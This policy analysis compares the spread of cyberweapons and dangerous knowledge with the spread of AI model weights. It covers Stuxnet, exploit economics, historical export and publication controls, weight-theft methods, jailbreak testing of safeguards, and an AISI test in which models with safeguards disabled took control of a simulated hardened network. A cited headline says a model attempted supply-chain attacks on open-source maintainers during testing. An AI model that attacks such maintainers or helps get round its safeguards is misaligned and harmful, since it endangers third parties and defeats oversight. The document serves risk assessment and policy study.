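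Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers but was designed to leave almost all of them alone. According to Symantec's analysis, it looked for Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It then checked whether a controller was running at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It changed the motors' speed only if they were also turning at speeds typical of centrifuges, and it hid the altered instructions from the engineers. A factory that made paper or cement would not have met these conditions.

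Writing such a payload required detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and somewhere to test the code. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates that the malware cost $3 million to $20 million to develop, in 2005 dollars. A former head of the CIA put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including human spying and building mock centrifuges. If both estimates are roughly right, the code accounted for no more than about 2 percent of the cost. Somebody who copied the code would still have to pay for new spying and testing to attack a different plant.

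In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued more broadly that hacking adds a little to the power of states that are already strong. He reasoned that only a rich state could have gathered the intelligence, built the test site and accepted so much uncertainty about whether the attack would work, and that the result was a temporary setback for Iran. Many writers had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Stuxnet, that hacking would let weak countries and small groups threaten strong ones.

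Other parts of Stuxnet were easier to reuse. One of its exploits ran a program as soon as a user opened a folder containing a specially made shortcut file, for example on a USB stick. The exploit had nothing to do with centrifuges, and criminals were using the same flaw within weeks, before Microsoft patched it in August 2010. Other attackers could also copy Stuxnet's general method of hiding its changes from the engineers, though they would have to rewrite the code for different equipment.

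The need to tailor an attack to its target therefore limits attacks on machinery much more than attacks on data. Office computers around the world store files in the same few ways, so a program that encrypts files at a Ukrainian bank will work just as well at a Danish shipping company. WannaCry and NotPetya did not have to be tested on replicas of their targets, as Stuxnet was on mock centrifuges.

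### Does an attacker need an organisation?

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets asks why so many states have set up military hacking units and so few have achieved much with them. He lists five things that a unit needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He thinks people matter most, including analysts who understand the target, system administrators, translators and lawyers as well as hackers. The infrastructure includes servers for controlling an attack and places to train and test. A government that buys or steals an exploit gets only one of the five.

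The cost of replacing expired exploits supports this view. Tierney and colleagues simulated a programme for the US Marine Corps that had to keep at least five cyberweapons working at all times. The Marines would develop 100 exploits and other components over five years, at a cost of about $125 million to $375 million. If flaws disappeared as quickly as software makers issue minor updates, the Marines would need 200, and the cost could reach $625 million. These figures are rough because they rest on the prices that one broker advertised for exploits. But they show why a stolen tool is no substitute for a team that can make more. A thief without such a team has nothing to use once the patch comes out, whereas BUSBY's developers took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit.

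The escaped tools in the previous section are evidence against this. APT31 and the criminals who used Coruna only had to adapt exploits that already worked, and the leaked version of DarkSword was easier to deploy than earlier versions. In these cases, someone else had already done the work that would otherwise have taken a large organisation.

A customer can also pay for the organisation needed to keep a hacking tool working. Commercial surveillance companies charge about $100,000 to $800,000 for each device a customer wants to break into, according to Halstead and Righetti. The customer can use the tool but does not get the exploit's code, and the company's staff maintain the tool.

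Smeets is writing about military operations, so these cases contradict him less than they seem to. An army that wants to disable an air-defence network at a particular hour has to get into that network, stay hidden and know what its code will do there. A criminal who puts an exploit on a fake finance website can wait for somebody with an old phone to visit. The lack of an organisation is therefore a much bigger obstacle to the army than to the criminal, so this limit protects individual high-value targets better than it protects the public.

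### Who would release a destructive worm?

Some people who could cause enormous damage choose not to. Halstead and Righetti tried to measure this in a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts responded in July and August 2025. In a second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, all thirteen superforecasters but only four experts responded.

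Everyone received a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. The participants could not discuss their answers with each other. Most of the questions were about hypothetical events, so nobody can ever score the answers to those questions.

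In the second round, participants estimated how likely it was that, within a year, at least one attacker of a given kind would be willing to launch a worm that damages data, if able to. The table gives the median answers and the participants' rough estimates of how many such attackers exist.

| Kind of attacker | Number in the world | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
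| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Much of the difference between hobbyists and states comes from group size. If a million hobbyists each decide independently, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is willing even if each has only about a one in 217,000 chance of being willing. The superforecasters' 5 percent for the five leading states works out at about 1 percent for each state. On these figures, each of those states is over 2,000 times as likely to be willing as each hobbyist. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their question mixes willingness with group size, and say they should perhaps have treated the number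 of attackers separately.

Attackers also have reasons to hold back. A state that releases a worm risks retaliation, and the worm may hurt the state itself or its allies, as NotPetya hurt Russian companies. The state could instead use the same exploit for spying, which other governments largely tolerate. Criminal groups worry about the police. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, a worm that infected around 10 million computers from 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, but it made arrests after the DarkSide group attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline and caused a diplomatic dispute. Individuals face prison too, but some have cared more about politics, showing off or causing damage.

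Individuals released many worms when this was easier. ILOVEYOU infected roughly 50 million computers in 2000 and corrupted documents on some of them. By one estimate, it took about two weeks of one person's work. But only 4 of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 damaged data directly, and individuals probably made two of those. Most of the others clogged networks, sent spam or attacked particular websites. This history is good evidence that some individuals will release a disruptive worm, but weaker evidence that they will release one designed to destroy files.

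The participants disagreed most about the middle of the table. For teams of ten, Halstead and Righetti gave 4 percent because criminal groups have much to lose and no terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm. The superforecasters may have given 90 percent because this class contains hundreds of teams, including some terrorist groups, and only one has to be willing. Individual answers also varied widely within each group of participants, and because there were only four experts, one changed answer could move their median a long way.

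### If the capability barrier fell

Halstead and Righetti estimate the yearly chance of an attack from each kind of attacker by multiplying willingness by capability. For lone professional hackers, they put the chance of developing an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue at 0.1 percent, the chance of building the rest of the worm at 8 percent and willingness at 85 percent. Multiplied together, these give less than a 0.01 percent chance of an attack each year. If somebody gave these hackers the exploit, the chance would rise to about 7 percent, which is higher than the roughly 4 percent the same method gives for both kinds of state team combined.

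In the first round, the participants also considered a future in which AI models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits within three months. They assumed that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. In this scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

The 7 percent figure depends heavily on whether a lone hacker could build the rest of the worm within a year. No known individual matched WannaCry after the EternalBlue leak, but that does not show whether one could have done so given a year, because most owners were likely to patch their systems within a few months. If the median expert's estimate of zero is right, the exploit would be useless to a lone hacker trying to build such a worm. Halstead and Righetti add that an AI model good at writing exploits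 would probably also be good at writing the rest of a worm, in which case it would remove both obstacles.

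## How well did earlier attempts to control copyable knowledge work?

Patches and caution limit the harm after a hacking tool has escaped, but governments have also tried to stop or slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. Five such attempts, most of them American, concerned a bomb design, encryption software, research on a dangerous virus, spyware, and the software flaws that intelligence agencies find. Officials stepped in at different stages, and determined people usually got around the controls.

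### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "restricted data" unless the government declassifies them. People call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland relied on public sources and interviews. On 9 March the federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it, and on 28 March he explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) why he was prepared to continue the ban.

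The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous when a skilled writer selects and combines them, and Warren largely agreed. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in making a hydrogen bomb, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since making one takes a large, sophisticated industry. As an example of a dead end, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left a seemingly elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

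Warren also thought that wrongly allowing publication would be worse than wrongly silencing the magazine, because silencing it was a mistake that could be corrected later, while a nuclear war could not be undone. He wrote that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but that there are times when "time itself may be very important."

The ban lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Charles Hansen, a hobbyist, then described the main ideas in a letter to another senator. A newspaper in Madison published that letter in September, and the Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress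 H-Bomb Articles* reported. Morland's article appeared in November.

The lawsuit may have helped the secret get out. A press report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, said government nuclear experts believed that somebody had leaked material from the secret court filings. The Progressive's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, says the government admitted it had mistakenly declassified scores of equally revealing documents and put them in public libraries. One of Warren's opinions in the case was secret, so the defendants could not read it.

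No public evidence shows that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. This is weak evidence against Warren's ruling, because the industrial obstacles he described remained after the article was published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the born-secret rule is still law and that no other court has directly ruled on it.

### Encryption software

In the early 1990s, the US government treated encryption software, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with keys 40 bits long. There are about a trillion such keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break one using idle computers. The 128-bit keys available to American customers had about 300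 trillion trillion times as many possibilities.

People abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules restricted software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the code of a later version. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

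Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

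Mark and Scher note that the appeal judges did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. They think model weights are more like object code, because engineers do not use the individual numbers to communicate. They predict that US courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech but not weights. The question is unsettled because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts have often let the government restrict software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, one upheld an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

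In January 2000 the US government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a single review. By then, strong encryption was easy to find outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

The controls had more effect on ordinary users, who mostly use whatever encryption their software comes with. For several years, the international versions of popular American browsers came with 40-bit keys. An intelligence agency could therefore read ordinary traffic more easily, even though careful criminals and foreign governments had better encryption. But the weak keys also exposed these users to anyone else who could break them. In 2015, long after the rules changed, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers into using export-grade keys, which some websites still accepted.

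### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without details that could help someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back while the dispute continued.

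Those who wanted the details removed argued that the virus could cause a terrible pandemic and that few people needed the full methods. Their opponents replied that scientists in countries with H5N1 outbreaks could use the details to recognise dangerous changes in the virus. Editors, reviewers and colleagues had also already seen the results. Even people who favoured sharing the full papers with selected scientists had no system for choosing those scientists or stopping the papers from spreading further.

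In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reversed itself at the end of March, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It had heard new evidence that the papers could help monitor outbreaks, and it concluded that the revised versions would not immediately help anyone misuse the research. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the agenda of the board's meeting was one-sided. The Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one.

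Both papers were out by late June, about six months after the board's first recommendation. Research was disrupted for longer. Leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research of this kind for about three years. A funding decision could prevent an experiment from happening, while the proposed redactions concerned results that already existed.

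### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods their exporters should need a licence to sell. In 2013 they added some spyware to the list after revelations that Western companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team had supplied spyware that contributed to human rights abuses, as Lawfare recounts.

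The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) explains that the rules cover systems for producing, controlling or delivering "intrusion software". Such software evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to extract or change data, or sometimes to take control of the computer.

Security researchers objected that this also describes tools they use for defence. For example, companies pay testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses. A researcher who reports a flaw may also send the software's maker an exploit to prove the flaw is real. If the maker is in another country, sending it could count as an export.

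US officials proposed a US version of the rules in 2015 but withdrew it after hundreds of comments, most of them critical. The computer company HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response from some of the controls. The US rules took effect in 2022, nine years after the original agreement.

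Bromley and Brockmann report that companies are still unsure whether they need an export licence for exploits they write only to test a client's defences. Britain is the only country to have published guidance specifically on these controls. Governments also disagree about whether it counts as an export when a customer uses spyware on the seller's server without downloading it. EU governments can require a licence for surveillance tools that are not on the control list if buyers might use them for repression, but there are no reports of any government using this power.

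The controls have at least given governments the power to refuse a sale. Swiss authorities refused to let companies export software to Turkey and telecommunications equipment to China, and both refusals led to court cases. But sellers can often get around the controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes the findings of *Mythical Beasts*, an Atlantic Council report on brokers and resellers. The Israeli company Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to sell its spyware outside Israel and avoid export controls. Brokers typically add 10 to 15 percent to the price of an exploit, which is unlikely to deter a government.

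The spyware business can also move to countries with looser rules. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market*, tighter regulation elsewhere, particularly in Europe, has helped the industry grow in countries such as India. Panagiotopoulos puts the market at more than 500 companies and other participants in over 40 countries. The market has clearly grown despite the controls, but nobody has measured how much larger it would be without them.

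### The Pall Mall Process and Operation Zero

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments and companies to agree on standards for the trade in spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. About 100 countries have bought such tools or services, according to British intelligence figures in Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

Twenty-seven governments, including the US, have signed *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). They promised to license exports for a specific user and a lawful purpose, and to look for ways to exclude irresponsible suppliers from government contracts. They also promised to develop measures to discourage people who leave government hacking jobs from misusing their skills. Such measures would be relevant to someone like Peter Williams, who had worked for Australian intelligence before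 he stole his employer's exploits.

The code is voluntary, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. Israel and India, both home to spyware companies, have not joined. The process also leaves out tools that governments develop themselves, such as the NSA's EternalBlue. Some human rights lawyers worry that describing "responsible" use makes spyware seem acceptable. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a German foreign policy institute, is more positive about starting with a small group of like-minded countries. She says drafting the code led governments to debate their use of such tools for the first time.

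Guidelines for industry followed in November 2026. They recommend risk assessments, technical limits on access and continuous checks on who can use a tool (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Human rights groups had also wanted mandatory kill switches, which could let a supplier disable a tool after selling it. The guidelines are voluntary too, and it is too early to know whether companies will follow them.

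On 24 February 2026, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had bought Williams's stolen exploits, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. The State Department used a law against trade-secret theft for the first time, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans are now legally barred from doing business with the broker, and any assets it has in the US are frozen.

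Operation Zero had already said that it would sell only to customers from non-NATO countries, according to HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*, which reprints the Treasury's statement. The sanctions may therefore drive away few buyers, but they could deter some sellers. Operation Zero has offered millions of dollars to independent researchers, and Americans among them now risk prosecution for accepting. The sanctions would probably not have stopped Williams, who was already breaking the law.

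### Should a government keep a flaw secret?

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for spying and other operations. The process existed before the EternalBlue leak, but the White House published its current rules only in November 2017. A board from several departments considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is to the government. The rules favour disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reviews decisions to keep a flaw.

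Supporters of keeping some flaws secret can argue that outsiders rarely find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. Disclosing most flaws therefore gives up a useful source of intelligence to prevent an attack that may never happen. Other governments would probably keep their own stockpiles anyway. A patch can also help attackers find the flaw and use it against people who are slow to update.

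But everyone who uses the software, including the agency's own citizens, is exposed for as long as the agency stays silent. The NSA kept EternalBlue for at least five years. If the chance of an outsider disclosing such a flaw is 5.7 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 25 percent. This estimate excludes theft, which can expose a whole collection of exploits at once. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, users would have had about five years to install a patch before WannaCry, instead of two months.

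Baram notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to require governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. She proposed an international version of the VEP, and wanted agencies to warn companies immediately when somebody steals a tool. The Pall Mall governments have since promised to define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out that the governments did not promise to tell a software's maker when they buy or use a zero-day.

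Outsiders cannot judge how well the American process works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but this figure counts minor flaws the same as serious ones like the one EternalBlue exploited. In the first official figures, for 2023, agencies reported disclosing 39 flaws, including ten they had earlier decided to keep, but did not report how many they still held. Agencies can also avoid deciding whether to disclose a flaw by paying to use a tool without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI said it was not submitting the method a contractor had used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone for review because it did not know how the method worked.

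AI may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because the 5.7 percent estimate comes from a time when people did most of the searching. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find. Alan Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and other software seemed to agree. Their experience is with openly reported flaws, so it may not apply to the obscure ones in a government stockpile. But if rediscovery becomes common, an agency that keeps a flaw secret will have less time to use it and will leave the public in more danger.

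### What the controls acted on

| Attempt | What officials tried to control | When | Delay for others | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | An explanation of the design | Before publication | About six months | A ban on a magazine article |
| Encryption | Software exports | After strong methods were public | Little for determined users, several years for many ordinary ones | Weaker security and lost sales |
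| Bird flu papers | Details of the methods | After the experiments, before publication | About six months | Held-up papers and a year's pause in research |
| Spyware | Sales to foreign customers | Before each export | Unknown | Licences and legal uncertainty |
| VEP | Knowledge of a flaw | Before the software's maker knew | Until rediscovery, theft or disclosure, sometimes years | Continued exposure to attack |

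The controls on text and code usually failed because somebody outside them had another copy or could produce one. A court could stop *The Progressive* from publishing, but not every newspaper that received a letter containing similar information. Export officials could stop an American company from selling strong encryption abroad, but foreign companies could write their own. Only the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) regularly delays others for years, largely because it starts when few people know about the software flaw.

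Controls on materials do not have this weakness, because plutonium cannot be copied. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from non-state groups. But governments also restricted nuclear materials throughout that period, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy contributed. The aftermath of the *Progressive* case suggests that the materials mattered more, at least for the hydrogen bomb. Its basic design has been public since 1979, but few countries have built one.

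People and institutions are also harder to copy than files, and governments can punish or reward them. Prosecutors sent Williams to prison, and officials stopped some virus experiments by withholding money. But Williams sold exploits for three years before he was caught, and a laboratory can find another funder. A government also has little power over people in countries that won't cooperate.

### Is delay worth having?

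Delaying the spread of knowledge can be enough when events move quickly. In February 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and chose heavy water instead, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. Mark and Scher quote the historian Arvin Quist, who thinks the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American result.

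Szilard's group had advantages that later censors lacked. Few people knew the result, the scientists withheld it voluntarily, and the Germans had no public lawsuit from which to learn what to look for. The war also made a delay of a few years extremely valuable. The six months the government gained in the *Progressive* case mattered much less, because a country starting work on a hydrogen bomb would need years to build the necessary industry. Delaying the spread of an exploit by even a month can be valuable if a patch is available and people use the time to install it.

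Famous cases may also make secrecy look less effective than it is, because reporters cover failed attempts to suppress an article but don't hear about the successful ones. Historians know about the graphite paper only because someone eventually revealed it.

Opponents argue that controls mostly burden people who obey them. Zimmermann wrote in 1991 that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." The encryption rules fit this argument fairly well, because they weakened software for ordinary customers while criminals could download PGP. The Wassenaar controls caused similar problems for security researchers, who consulted lawyers about exports that a thief would make regardless of the rules.

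However, a control on law-abiding people can still keep a tool from a dangerous user who depends on them. Some governments buy spyware because they cannot develop it themselves, and many of their suppliers are registered companies that want to stay in business. Refusing those companies a licence may cut off such a government, or at least force it to find a more expensive or less reliable supplier. The encryption controls were much less likely to work this way because anyone could get a good free program without going through a company.

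## How is copying an AI model like copying a cyberweapon, and how is it different?

Export officials could not keep the encryption program PGP inside the United States, because anyone abroad who had a copy could make more. An exploit and a file of model weights can spread the same way. But an exploit does one job and usually works for only a limited time, while a powerful model can do many jobs, including writing new exploits. A model's maker can also let millions of people use it without giving any of them a copy.

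| | Exploit | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually small enough to email | More than a terabyte for the largest open-weight models |
| What a holder needs to run it | An ordinary computer | Specialised chips, bought or rented |
| What it can do | Break into computers that have a particular flaw | Many tasks, which may include finding flaws and writing exploits |
| What ends its usefulness | A patch, on each computer that has it | No single patch |
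| Who else wants it | Spies, police and security testers | Programmers, defenders and ordinary users |
| What the maker can do after losing a copy | Report the flaw, so that the software's maker can fix it | Warn people, but not disable the copy |
| Use without a copy | Possible, through a surveillance company | Common, through hosted access |

### Copies that nobody can recall

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and soon put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, The Decoder reported. One copy on the site consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or roughly 1.6 terabytes. It would take less than four hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and would fit on a portable drive.

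After that, the developer's usual controls no longer work. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that users who run a model on their own machines bypass request limits, access controls and monitoring. It also becomes hard to trace an attack back to the model used in it.

When the NSA lost EternalBlue, it could at least tell Microsoft, whose patch protected everyone who installed it, but an AI company whose weights are stolen has nobody to ask for such a patch.

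### How could somebody steal the weights?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Some are familiar, like guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired and breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets of some kind.

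The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. They disagreed more about what the best-equipped states could do, partly because most of those states' operations never become public.

RAND also described one leak of a leading model and arguably a second. Meta's Llama appeared online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks seem to have come from people who were allowed to have a copy, as Peter Williams was at Trenchant.

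The size of the weights gives a company some protection, because a terabyte leaving its network is easier to notice than an exploit. But a company that sells hosted access has to keep the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet, so it cannot isolate them as Trenchant isolated its code. RAND suggests giving staff software that lets them use the weights but not copy out the whole file. That restriction might have stopped someone like Williams, who carried files out on a drive.

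RAND defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker. According to De Gregorio, a 2025 draft of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers referred to the third level and called for programmes against insider threats. The third level is meant to withstand attackers such as hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Only the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable state operations, so a company could meet the draft's standard and still be vulnerable to the kind of group that copied the NSA's EpMe.

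These estimates date from 2024 and assume the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, so they are a poor guide to how well a leading AI company protects its weights now. Companies also have good reasons to keep their security details private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what level any of them has reached.

### What a thief still needs

Training a leading model was already expensive by 2024. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand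 tokens (about 750 words).

That price assumes access to the right machines. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible hardware. A hobbyist is unlikely to own such a server, but a criminal group could buy or rent one.

Hardware also limits how quickly someone can use a stolen model. A model as large as Kimi K3 could not run on an ordinary office computer, so it could not spread itself as WannaCry did, but it could help someone write a small worm that spreads that way.

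### A model can produce new exploits

A patch can stop an exploit that a model has written, but whoever holds the model can then use it to look for another flaw.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach this level and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

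The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, soon found that Astra models could defeat a fairly strong defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and a security company built the network without deliberately planting a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

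The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and their goal was to take administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median time and cost of a run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models devised experiments to learn how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools.

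Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intruders. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

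Twelve successes out of twelve would not be surprising even if the true success rate on this network were only 80 percent, and it is less certain how the models would do on other networks. Even so, the test involved much more than running a stolen exploit. An exploit is only one of the five things that Smeets thinks a hacking unit needs, while a model like GPT-6.2 Astra also provides tools and does some of the work that would otherwise require skilled people. Somebody who obtained such a model would still need servers to attack from and, against a well-run company, a way to avoid the people watching its network.

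Someone might look for another model's weights at a company like the fictional one. A model that can break into its research systems could therefore make stealing weights easier, though a real AI company should have staff watching for intruders.

### What the provider can see

A provider that hosts a model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. OpenAI tests its safeguards with prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and reviews more of their activity.

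Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once may fail every time. Each failure also gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker's account, whereas someone who has the weights can keep trying in private.

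Attackers have used hosted models successfully. Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025), a Russian news report, summarises Anthropic's account of a campaign that September. Anthropic said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate around 30 attacks on companies and government bodies, and had stolen data from four of them. China denied involvement. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic did not prevent the thefts, but nobody could have made that estimate so easily if the hackers had been running a downloaded model.

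Withdrawing a model affects far more people than disabling an exploit. Companies use models to write ordinary software, and defenders use them to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic, for example, gives its Mythos 5 model to selected companies so that they can find and patch vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The NSA's EternalBlue exploit did not have millions of legitimate users who lost a tool when Microsoft patched the flaw.

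### How a model's abilities reach other people

Stealing a model's file is only one way to obtain its capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also lists leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, independent development, and releases by foreign or competing developers.

In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. The original weights never leave the provider's machines. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that this works on a developer's own model, by training six smaller models on answers from R1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges does not show how much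 of Claude's ability they acquired.

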